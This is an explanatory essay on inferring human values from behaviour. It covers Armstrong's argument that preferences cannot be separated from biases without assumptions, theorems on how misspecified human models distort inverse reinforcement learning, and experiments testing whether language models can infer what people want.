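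He tests this on a harder case from Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right card. The remaining cards read "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice", and Bob says "Aquatic". Alice's program has a map of how closely Bob associates words, and picks the card nearest to his clue. The map is wrong, so she picks "New York". The map gets worse with every round because she updates it in the wrong direction.

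Alice may be trying to win with a terrible map of Bob's associations, or trying to lose with a good one. On this evidence alone, the map would be better described as the negative of Bob's associations. But if it is part of a larger model of Bob that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, and it works as a map of words in other contexts, Armstrong thinks an observer could reasonably say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing. This judgement depends on how the map connects to the rest of Alice's program, so it is easier to make when the program is more complete and may be impossible when the program is short.

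### Why the labels need assumptions too

*An algorithm with preferences* distinguishes what an agent does (its output), what it is (its algorithm) and what it wants, which is an interpretation of its output and possibly of its algorithm. Researchers often hide this interpretation by describing an agent from the start as maximising a given quantity.

Armstrong draws an agent as a diagram with three modules. Observations go into beliefs and preferences, which both feed an action selector. If someone erased the labels, an observer could restore them with beliefs and preferences swapped, and the arrows would still fit. The observer could also redraw the boundaries so that beliefs and preferences only pass information along and the action selector includes everything else. This description is simpler than the sensible one because nobody has to specify where the real modules begin and end. It is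 the indifferent reading of the woman's day, now applied to her brain as well as her behaviour. If the preferences module expands instead, the result is the greedy reading or its reversal.

To exclude such descriptions, the observer needs what Armstrong calls structural assumptions. One is that new observations change beliefs quickly and preferences slowly. Others are that sudden changes in preferences tend to come with personal crises, and that a red face and shouting mean anger. With enough of these assumptions, only something that is clearly a preference would be labelled as one. But someone has to supply them, because observation alone can reveal no more than the unlabelled algorithm. The slow-change assumption helps to tell preferences from beliefs, but it can't show whether the woman wants to be healthy or ill, because the reversed rewards change exactly as slowly as the original ones.

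One reader doubted that a brain must contain any part that could be labelled as its preferences. Onlookers might calculate preferences from many features of an agent, without any module of the agent doing the same calculation. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot, just as people use them to interpret one another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise, and traces the practice of defining them by preferences to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. An observer who searches a brain for preferences is therefore using a concept from theories of choice, and the brain's parts may not correspond to it.

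Neuroscience offers limited help so far. The second Alice post suggests that functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, can to some extent show how a brain handles concepts and images. But to infer what people want, an observer must also know which outcomes they regard as better, and whether that attitude counts as a preference or a bias. Armstrong wrote that neuroscience could establish whether people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias. He then admitted that he may have been "a bit glib", because such uses are still mostly science fiction.

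### The exchange under the Alice post

A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, apparently Jessica Taylor, argued that the shared assumptions are no easier to learn than the values. Taylor had already warned Armstrong in 2016 that even unlimited data might not separate what people want from their irrationality.

The commenter granted that learning people's methods of inference might save computation, since a machine could reuse them for everyone. But these methods are as unidentifiable as the values, and they can also be wrong. Suppose I think you want X, but with more thought and better information I would conclude that you want Y. A machine that copies my present method will conclude that you want X. To reach Y, it would have to know how my thinking is limited.

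Armstrong asked what it means to say that someone "actually" has values Y. The commenter offered only a partial definition, which was what an observer would conclude after long reflection and with plenty of information. After conceding that the assumptions are no easier to extract, Armstrong based his argument on what he calls proto-preferences, which he thought a machine could identify.

People make mental models of real or imagined situations and mark some outcomes in them as better or worse than others. A proto-preference is one of these models together with its mark. For example, a man who winces when he pictures himself running for the bus without breakfast has a proto-preference against it. Armstrong would find proto-preferences inside the brain and combine them in a way that respects people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. He would give some very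 little weight but was reluctant to discard any.

He argued that this does not contradict his theorem, because he defines preferences by what happens inside a person and not by behaviour. What people say, what they choose and how others read them all become ways of measuring the same thing, and the definition makes it possible to tell when a method stops working, for instance when someone has a reason to lie. He acknowledged that the approach still makes the normative assumption that proto-preferences, once combined, correspond to what the person really wants.

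The commenter called this usefully specific but listed six remaining concerns. Four were about what happens when a machine uses a person's models:

- The models describe the person's own situation, so a machine in a different situation would need the person's way of making models instead.
- If the person is wrong about engineering, a machine that copies the person's models will be wrong in the same way.
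- A machine that considers many more actions will put the models into stranger cases, where they will often give bad answers.
- The models may mean little without the senses, tools and social surroundings that the person uses them with.

The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would say their field could not do this within ten years. Finally, the problem of identification remained. Someone who imagines a friend's point of view has a model of the friend in their head, including the friend's likes and dislikes, and a machine would have to know that these belong to the friend. It would also have to decide how far reflexes express values.

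Armstrong replied to the concerns about models with the example of someone who believes they should help a drowning person if it is easy. The terms in this belief are vague, but each has clear central cases, so a machine could treat the preference as strong in those cases and weaker in less typical ones. It could also split the belief into a wish that the drowning person gets help and a wish to get the credit. The machine should then help the believer carry out the rescue or, if that fails, rescue the person itself by whatever means it has, including technology the believer has never heard of.

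This is a reasonable answer to the worry about copying mistakes in engineering, because the wish concerns the drowning person and doesn't depend on any method of rescue. But Armstrong granted that the machine must first work out what "drowning" and "help" mean. He responded to the concern about identification by saying that he doesn't see reflexes as expressing values, although people's attitudes to their own reflexes count as meta-preferences. This settles the case of reflexes by adding another assumption, and he did not explain how a machine would separate the friend's likes from the person's own. Despite the six concerns, the commenter was more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values.

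### Whether a few assumptions are enough

How practical either route is depends on how many assumptions a machine needs. In the optimistic one of two scenarios Armstrong described in 2020, the designers label a few examples. They might specify that anchoring is a bias in a particular case, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to think of actions they have never seen. The machine uses these examples to form its own categories of preference, belief and bias, which turn out to be close to the human ones.

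This seems contradictory, because a few labels contain little information and separating preferences from biases may require a lot. Armstrong hopes the labels would give a machine a rough idea of what a preference is, so that it could begin to use the huge amount of information in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels about what people want and how they go wrong. He has guessed that the first 2 per cent of the work might be the hardest and the remaining 98 per cent easy.

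Without assumptions about how to interpret it, a library of human writing is just more behaviour to explain. One of the simplest explanations of a person and the library is that the person is always rational and that people had reasons to write the books, which may be no more truthful than a dishonest politician's speech. Even a sincere text needs interpretation. Armstrong found a quotation, attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would check whether Herodotus wrote it, what he had lived through, and how warfare has changed since. To interpret the quotation this way, the reader would already need to understand what beliefs and preferences are.

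In the pessimistic scenario, the labels never make the library usable, because the parts of the mind are too entangled. Armstrong considers anchoring formally very close to a taste, and very different from racial bias or hindsight bias, which also differ greatly from each other. If he is right, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. This could happen because the brain reuses its parts, as when the moral concern with purity reuses some of the emotion of disgust. *Cognitive uncertainty* describes a similar dispute among economists about patterns in how people judge probabilities and choose between lotteries. Some attribute these patterns to separate biases, or even to preferences, and others to a shared habit of giving rough answers when a problem is complex.

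A machine in this scenario would do well on the labelled examples and go wrong beyond them. Correcting its mistakes would help only until it reached the next area without labels. More intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help a machine classify pictures correctly if someone had labelled its examples wrongly. Looking for the part of the brain that interprets other people, which Armstrong calls the Human Agency Interpreter, may not help either. That part may be as entangled as the rest of the brain, and the machine would then already need a human theory of mind to find it.

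Armstrong feels that a few assumptions will probably be enough, but more than some optimists believe. He has no measurements to support this, and wants researchers to find out which scenario is true. *Three anchorings* suggests a small test. In each of three cases, a buyer pays different prices for chocolates when one detail changes. The detail is a number in the first case, an attitude in the second and the taste in the third. People regard the first as clearly a bias, the second as debatable and the third as clearly a preference. If the optimistic scenario is true, a machine that had seen labels only for other kinds of choice should sort the three cases as people do.

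A larger experiment could label examples of five kinds of bias and test the machine on 15 other kinds. In the optimistic scenario, its accuracy on those 15 should rise sharply after a few labels, then rise again when it reads psychology papers that were of little use to it before the labels. In the pessimistic scenario, labels for one bias would improve its judgement of that bias and perhaps one or two similar ones, and the papers would add almost nothing. The examples would have to be new, because a language model trained on human text could otherwise pass by recalling that textbooks list anchoring as a bias. Since people supply the correct answers, the researchers should compare the machine's score with how often two people agree about the same cases.

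## How wrong the assumptions can be before the inference fails

A machine's assumptions about people will be approximate, however it gets them. Whether value learning is doable in practice therefore depends on how much errors in those assumptions distort what the machine infers people want.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model of human choice and the way people choose. Suppose the man with the alarm clock snoozes on 19 mornings out of 20, although getting up at once is worth 0.2 more to him. A machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that snoozing is worth ln 19, or about 2.9, more to him, because that difference in value would produce these odds. Watching him for longer reduces the standard error of this estimate from about 1 after 20 mornings to 0.1 after 2,000, but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the true value.

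A designer could allow for the habit by adding a constant pull towards the snooze button. The pull has to be about 3.1 to explain his behaviour. If the designer sets it at 3, the machine infers that getting up is better by 0.06. If the designer sets it at 2.9, the machine infers that snoozing is better by 0.04. Any error in the pull changes the inferred difference in value by the same amount. An error of more than 0.2 in the wrong direction reverses what this man seems to want, but an error of that size would not if getting up were worth 2 more to him.

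The machine's predictions can't reveal the error, because it predicts 19 snoozes in 20 with any of these settings. Steinhardt and Evans make this point about machine learning in general, which is good at predicting observable signals but less helpful for inferring hidden quantities. They add that misspecification can involve more than biases, such as when a machine has only a short record of each person. A week of someone's marathon training contains a lot of cold, wet running and no marathon, so a machine that looks for the reward within that week will infer that the person likes running in the rain. Rohin Shah notes that a complete record of the person's policy would remove this particular problem.

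People's behaviour also changes as they learn. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on modelling uncertain or biased people assumed that their policy stays fixed. A newcomer to a town may eat in several bad restaurants before finding a good one, and a machine that makes this assumption will count the early meals as evidence that the newcomer likes those restaurants.

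### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches the standard planners can survive. Let f be the planner the machine assumes, g the person's real planner, and R* the person's real reward function. With unlimited data, the machine settles on a reward function R_h for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The model is misspecified if f and g differ. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R_h is always equivalent to R*, and they use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

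| Assumed planner | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies | Mismatches that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | none | none |
| Noisily rational | any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a different amount of noise |
| Earns a bonus for varied choices | some, but with no simple description | a different size of bonus |

The noisily rational model tolerates much larger departures from its assumptions than the optimal model does. Suppose a canteen's salad is worth 3 to a woman, its soup 2 and its cake 1. A noisily rational person with these values would order them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. She actually orders salad 60 per cent of the time, soup 10 per cent and cake 30 per cent, because the cake tempts her. A machine using the noisily rational model correctly infers that she likes salad best, but it also wrongly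 infers that she likes cake more than soup. It will choose well for her while there is salad, but if the salad runs out it will give her cake instead of the soup she values more.

The man with the alarm clock falls outside this tolerance, because the action he takes most often is not the best one for him. In the theorem, a mistake is a slip if the person makes it less often than they choose the best action in the same situation, and a habit otherwise. The guarantee requires mistakes to be slips in every situation, so it doesn't apply to someone with even one such habit.

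None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the transition function, which describes where each action leads. The result for the discount factor surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. But they required the inferred reward function to have exactly the right optimal policies, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or transition function would lead to nearly correct results.

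### When the model is almost right

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) tested that presumption in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They needed a way to measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers doesn't work, because doubling every reward can move a reward function a long way without changing any choice. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be close together and lead to opposite choices.

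They use a distance called STARC. It first removes the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies in the given environment. From all the reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, it takes the one with the smallest numbers. It then scales this to length one. If s(R) is the result, the distance is

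$$d(R_1,R_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1)-s(R_2)\rVert_2$$

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart, and a reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any that doesn't. If the wrong reward function is used to choose between two policies, the worst possible regret is at most proportional to its distance from the right one.

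To calculate the STARC distance for a single choice, such as the canteen's, we subtract the average from the three values and scale them so that their squares add up to 1, then do the same for the values the machine inferred. The STARC distance between the two sets is 0.56, which is smaller than it would be for an unrelated reward function. STARC is a demanding standard, because the machine knows the woman's favourite dish and yet its inferred values are slightly further from the truth than a reward function on which all three dishes are worth the same.

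A planner f is ε-robust to g if d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). (The full definition has three more conditions, mainly to exclude odd cases such as a person whose behaviour is impossible under the model.) Theorem 1 covers any model that would recover the ranking of policies if it were correct, as noisy rationality would. Such a model is ε-robust to a real person if and only if that person acts exactly as the assumed kind of person would with wants at most ε away from the real person's. A bias is therefore tolerable if it looks like a small change in what the person wants, but the man's snoozing looks like a complete reversal.

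**Small changes in behaviour.** Theorem 3 shows that a model which always predicts nearly the right behaviour can still lead to the wrong wants. For any continuous planner, including the noisily rational one, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can move the inferred reward function almost as far as possible from the truth.

This is because people who are nearly indifferent make almost the same choices whichever option they prefer. Suppose coffee is worth 0.01 more to someone than tea, so that they choose coffee 50.25 per cent of the time. If a slight bias changes one choice in a hundred from coffee to tea, the machine infers that tea is worth 0.03 more, and the distance is 1, the largest possible.

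The person loses only 0.01 per cup from this error, and Skalse and Abate agree that such cases are not too worrying by themselves. But excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can make the numbers arbitrarily large while leaving the person almost indifferent.

By Theorem 4, a planner that potential shaping leaves unchanged is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong. This holds in any environment where actions make a difference.

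The traveller example from the earlier section shows why. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.5, the move to B is worth 0, and the onward move from B is worth 1. Suppose the traveller's discount factor is 0.89, but the machine assumes 0.9. The route through B is worth 0.89 to the traveller, so the machine has to find rewards that give this total with a discount factor of 0.9. It could choose 0 for the move to B and 0.99 for the onward move, leaving the direct move at 0.5. But −45 and 50.99 fit equally well, since −45 + 0.9 × 50.99 is also 0.89. At the traveller's real discount factor, those two rewards make the route worth only 0.38, so the direct move looks better. Larger numbers would make the error larger, however small the gap between the two discount factors.

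Theorem 5 is the corresponding result for a slightly wrong transition function, the model of where each action leads. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid, on which someone who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one walker gets a reward of 1 for each of these moves, while another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. For moves to the left, the signs of both walkers' rewards are reversed. Trying to step right is worth 1 on average to either walker, so both keep doing it. A machine whose model leaves out the slipping will infer that both like to move straight right, which is the opposite of what the second walker wants.

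These theorems describe the worst case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions could exclude the bad pairs, provided the true one stays in the set. Designers can also get some settings wrong without consequence. For example, a noisily rational model with the wrong amount of noise still ranks every policy correctly. When Skalse and Abate wrote, it was not known whether the discount theorem has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounting.

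### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts from an equally bad case but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its setting, a list of numbers θ describes the reward function, and the machine chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. The paper measures the error in the human model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model predicts the person's actions less accurately.

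Theorem 2 concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any data and any model of human behaviour, there is a possible person who behaves as closely to the model as one likes and would be likely to produce those data, but whose wants the machine infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their illustration, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ represents their preference. Someone with θ near 0 likes low settings, and someone with θ near 1 likes high ones. The machine infers from a single choice, at 1, that θ is near 1. But the person may have θ near 0 and wildly overvalue a tiny stretch of the dial around 1. Because the stretch can be arbitrarily narrow, this barely changes the person's behaviour overall.

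Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since their bias has to fall on exactly the actions the machine happens to observe. They therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

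$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi\big)$$

where θ* is the truth, θ̃ the machine's estimate, π* the person's real policy and π̃ the policy the model predicts for someone with the same wants. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to wants. The average on the right covers only the situations the person actually gets into, so the model may be wrong about the others.

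The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so to guarantee an estimate ten times closer to the truth, researchers have to reduce the divergence a hundredfold. The bound also doesn't help in the case of the man with the alarm clock. Given his true values, noisy rationality predicts that he will snooze on 45 per cent of mornings, but he snoozes on 95 per cent. That is a large divergence, about 0.59, so the theorem allows a large error in the inferred values.

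Even natural behaviour can violate the condition. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the person go up can't tell whether the reward is small or large.

Hong and colleagues then tested how errors grow in simulations. In three small grids, simulated people chose between a distant goal and a nearer, less valuable stopping point, with lava on the way, and the machine had to infer the value of the goal. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. As these biases grew, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

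They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the machine had to infer where the player thought the pad was. Ten people supplied the demonstrations, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the machine models of the player that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more human, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the inference.

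These results are encouraging for narrow value learning, but each experiment had only one unknown number. The mathematical bounds for particular biases are also very loose. In a grid like the one in the experiments, with five actions and a top reward of 3, the bound for mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 allows a divergence of 500, more than 800 times the figure for the man with the alarm clock.

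The theorems seem to conflict, because Skalse and Abate find that a slightly wrong discount factor can be disastrous, while Hong and colleagues find that its effect is limited. The main difference is that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that remains even with a correct model. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that ordinary distance is a poor measure of how much two reward functions differ.

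If the machine in the traveller example knows every reward except the one for the onward move from B, using a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.89 makes it infer a reward of 0.99 instead of 1, an error of about 1 per cent. If it knows none of the rewards, the pair −45 and 50.99 is also possible. Most learning methods are biased towards small numbers in some way, which would exclude that pair, but this helps only if the true rewards are small. A small modelling error is therefore much more dangerous when the designers know little about what the person could want.

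*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly separates the sources of error for a machine that learns from comparisons but can't observe the whole situation and has to estimate the hidden part. Errors in this estimate add a term to the error in the learned reward, alongside the usual error from limited data. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the added term unless the estimate also improves.

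### When the bias is known

Irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the machine models it correctly, as the optimist who risks the hole showed. *Human irrationality* gives a similar example from driving. A rational driver merges the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so a machine that knows the driver is short-sighted can tell whether they like speed.

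To find out how common this is, the researchers simulated people with different biases in 20 small random worlds. The machine had to work out which of 64 reward functions each person had. With enough data, every type of bias but one helped the machine do better, at one or more strengths, than it did with a perfectly rational person. The exception was modelled on people's uneven reactions to gains and losses. The most helpful were fairly strong optimism, a tendency to treat outcomes as more random than they are, and a moderate amount of noise.

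The researchers also let the machine treat biased people as noisily rational, and this sometimes led to worse results than ignoring their behaviour altogether. This is possible because a confident error can produce a higher loss than learning nothing. A machine that learns nothing gives each of the 64 reward functions the same probability and has a loss of ln 64, or about 4.2, while one that is confidently wrong and gives the true reward function a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9.

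Designers don't have to know a bias exactly to avoid this. The machine did better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. This favours hand-written models of mistakes, since psychologists know more about which biases people have than about how strong each one is in a given person. But the people were simulated, and each had a single bias. The researchers used simulated people because working out what real people truly wanted would itself require an assumption about their biases.

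### Comparisons from people who differ

Comparisons can mislead a machine even if every evaluator is perfectly rational. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks the options by Borda count when hidden context, such as how much each evaluator already knows about the subject, affects the answers. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others.

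Suppose a chatbot can explain a medicine in technical language, in plain language or in the style of a children's book. Sixty per cent of evaluators are experts, who rank the three answers in that order from best to worst. The other 40 per cent are beginners, who like the plain answer best and the technical one least. Every evaluator answers consistently.

| Answer | Wins against technical | Wins against plain | Wins against children's | Average |
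|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Children's | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most evaluators prefer the technical answer to either of the others, but the reward model ranks the plain one first. It predicts that evaluators will choose the plain answer over the technical one 58 per cent of the time, but they do so only 40 per cent of the time.

This happens because, if evaluators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores correctly predict each answer's total number of wins. An answer with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, even when no set of scores can match every comparison.

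The plain answer may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because the developers included the children's version, which nobody likes best. Without that version, the technical answer would have won by 60 to 40. The rule also doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. The technical answer would still win that two-way comparison if it were slightly more convenient for experts but led beginners to take a dangerous dose.

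According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons produce a score that reflects how the developers sampled the comparisons and which model and training objective they used, not a neutral "human preference". The survey adds that direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

Hidden context can also arise within one person. If the man with the alarm clock compares sleep and breakfast sometimes in the evening and sometimes at half past six, and the machine doesn't record the time, it will merge both sets of answers into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Developers could take a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the judgements, though they would still have to decide whose judgements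 should count.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

Designers can also reduce misspecification by influencing how people answer. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and his colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They aimed to change how people turn their wants into answers without changing the wants themselves.

Three studies with human participants tested the effects of showing people the quantities that a model assumes they use, such as the total reward of each fragment, training people to follow a particular model, and rewording the question. All three interventions significantly affected how closely the answers matched the intended model.

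The example of the two cars suggests that the wording of a question could affect the answer. Someone asked which car has done better so far would pick the one speeding towards the wall, but might pick the one that escaped with a scrape if asked which driver made better decisions. A designer who knows which model the algorithm assumes can ask the question that fits it. This can take very little effort, unlike searching for a better model.

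It is harder to show people the quantities outside an experiment, because calculating them requires already knowing the reward function. Training and rewording don't require this for each new comparison, but they make people's answers harder to interpret. Someone trained to judge by total reward learns to disregard the coming crash. If that person later ignores danger in an unfamiliar task, the answers won't show whether they don't mind danger or are following their training. The intervention helps only if people still want the same things afterward, which is another normative assumption.

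### Which errors designers can afford

A designer can check whether an error matters by varying the assumption and seeing whether the machine's advice changes. If the pull of the snooze button could be anywhere from 2 to 4, the man's data fit anything from snoozing being better by 0.9 to getting up being better by 1.1, so the machine should ask him or leave the alarm alone. If he snoozed on only one morning in 20, any pull from 2 to 4 would imply that he wants to get up, and the machine could act without knowing the exact value.

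By this test, an error in the amount of random noise is usually harmless, and so is a modest error in the strength of a correctly identified bias, as long as the options aren't close in value. Small errors about the person's discount factor or beliefs are tolerable when the designers already know most of what the person could want. That condition fits a parking assistant or a route planner much better than a machine that has to learn a person's values from scratch.

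The inference fails if the machine mistakes a habit for a want, because more data only make it more confident in the mistake. More data also can't correct the error of treating different people, or one person in different moods, as a single judge. If someone is nearly indifferent between tea and coffee, getting their preference wrong does almost no harm while they keep drinking both. But a machine that optimises hard for the inferred preference might remove coffee from every shop, including those whose customers want only coffee.

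## Whether language models already share the human assumptions

In the methods described so far, designers give a machine its assumptions about people. Armstrong also imagined an intelligent alien, again called Alice, who is trying to learn what people want and already has some assumptions of her own.

She soon notices that what people say depends on whether they are in public and whether they are upset. Members of her own species mean what they say in public under strong emotion, so she assumes that people do too. The evidence seems to support her. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then go out of their way to serve them, which fits the praise better than the mockery. When somebody calmly writes that strong emotions are authentic, she concludes that the writer has accidentally told the truth.

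People who try to correct Alice make things worse. If they explain her mistake calmly and in private, she gives their words no weight. She also agrees politely, because she thinks that is the custom in calm conversation, so they may not realise for a long time that they have failed. If they correct her in an emotional public speech, other people's speeches contradict it, and it sounds odd because they planned it in private. Alice notices this and adds to her theory the belief that an outburst planned in private is no more sincere than private talk. Armstrong points out that this belief is true, but it still takes her further from understanding people because it gives her a reason to ignore the correction.

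One reader expected Alice to be too uncertain to act, but her theory may predict what people do extremely well, perhaps better than people can, so she could be wrong about what they want without ever being surprised. Another reader suggested that she find a fact people have a motive to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements match it. This would work for facts like who broke a window, but she has no independent record of what people want. Someone else pointed out that the psychologists who design such tests start with roughly the same theory of mind as everyone else.

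Even people don't fully agree about the assumption she lacks. One commenter denied that calm private speech is closer to what people value, because some people use strong emotion to say what they would otherwise hold back. Armstrong calls the contrast a rough approximation.

He isn't sure whether Alice's problem is unsolvable, but he takes her case as a warning that she, and a machine too, may need much stronger assumptions than we expect. On the optimistic view, she needs only a few key assumptions and can learn the rest by observation. The story is invented, so it can't show how many assumptions she would need. A reader who favoured labelled examples observed that she could presumably learn from them which kind of speech to trust. But an alien who differed from us in ten such ways would need ten corrections, and she might misread each until she had accepted some of the others.

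### What human writing contains

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Suppose a story describes a woman who has sworn off cake, and the text stops just after she finishes a slice. To predict the next sentence well, the model must have learned that people who break a resolution usually regret it.

In novels, letters, court reports and advice columns, writers often say what somebody wanted, what they regretted and where they went wrong. Each such statement serves as one of Armstrong's labels, although nobody wrote it for that purpose. Writers also treat a drunken promise as weaker evidence than a sober one, and praise for a superior as weaker than a complaint behind the superior's back. A model that predicts this writing well has learned to make the distinctions that Alice gets wrong.

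The impossibility theorem still applies to this library as a record of behaviour. But to predict the library, a model only has to learn what people say about one another, without choosing between rival accounts of what they want. The designers can then make that choice by adding one normative assumption, that what people would generally say about someone's wants is roughly true. This assumption covers anger, drunkenness, regret and thousands of cases nobody has listed. If it works, Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a few assumptions are enough, becomes much more plausible.

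Language models may also supply what people take for granted when they interpret an action. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob sharing one burrito at a food truck. Sharing suggests that they are close if each could have bought a burrito, but it suggests very little if the truck had only one left. An observer therefore has to think of what else Alice and Bob could have done before inferring their relationship, a step that standard tests of such inferences usually skip. The paper uses language models to generate the alternatives that people would consider, and combines them with a structured model of how people infer relationships from actions.

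The text that language models learn from doesn't represent everyone equally. A model that has read far more American explanations of behavior than Indian ones may attribute people's actions to their character, as the Americans in Joan Miller's comparison did, even when those people are in India. Such a model would be more like a well-read foreigner than like the alien, rarely misunderstanding people completely but sometimes misjudging why they act.

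### How well models read people

Several recent experiments test whether language models can work out what someone wants or intends. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a task much like the one with the vegetarian café and the doughnut shop. An agent walks towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed, and the model must infer which food the agent prefers. In the full method, the language model considers several possible preferences and judges how likely the agent's actions would be under each. The method then combines these judgements using Bayes' rule.

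With this procedure, models came close to an ideal Bayesian calculation, and they did worse when they answered directly or wrote out their own reasoning. They seem able to predict roughly how a person with a given preference would act, but they don't reliably use that ability to infer the preference from the action. The comparison gave every model the same list of possible preferences, so it didn't test whether they would have come up with the right ones. It also measured the models against a calculation, so it doesn't show that they agree with people.

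*Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) compares models with human participants on a task where an assistant has to infer what a partner intends by an instruction. When the prompt included a few worked examples of the reasoning, neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from the participants in how often it identified the intent (p = 0.82 and p = 1.00). With a different prompt, GPT-4o differed significantly (p = 0.003) and DeepSeek-R1 nearly did (p = 0.053). A model that fully shared people's assumptions shouldn't depend so much on the prompt. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that the models and the participants understood the same instructions, since they could be right about different ones.

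Models are worse at inferring preferences from behaviour alone. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), models watched someone act in a simulated home and had to describe that person's preferences. Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly identified about 63 per cent of preferences between options and about 52 per cent of preferences about the order of actions, such as going to the sink before using the knife. A correct description was useful because once a model had stated this preference, it was far more likely to include the sink in its own plans.

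Some scenes were too hard for all the models. The models that worked from images succeeded on largely different examples in the two settings, which the paper takes as a sign that they were responding to particular scenes rather than following general rules. The task was also easier than value learning in one way. "Goes to the sink before using the knife" describes what someone does, but not whether they care about clean hands, are following a recipe or have a pointless habit.

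Language models fail most clearly on people's reasons for acting. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) had language models play this game and state the beliefs, desires and intentions behind each move. Human annotators and another language model then judged whether these accounts were consistent.

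The average correlation between the two sets of judgements was 0.28. The paper calls this moderate, but the model's verdicts account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the human ones. The correlation was 0.52 on whether a proposal matched the reasoning behind it, and 0.03 on whether the responder's reasoning matched the beliefs the researchers had assigned. The model often based its judgement on the final decision, and so approved accounts that the annotators had marked down as incoherent. This matters for value learning because the readings of the woman's day all lead to the same actions, so someone who judges an account of her wants by whether it leads to the right action will accept all of them.

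Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these experiments, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the kinds of error may last longer. For example, language models simulating particular people reproduced typical answers well but could barely predict who would answer higher or lower than average. So models may share the assumptions that people have in common and still misread anyone unusual.

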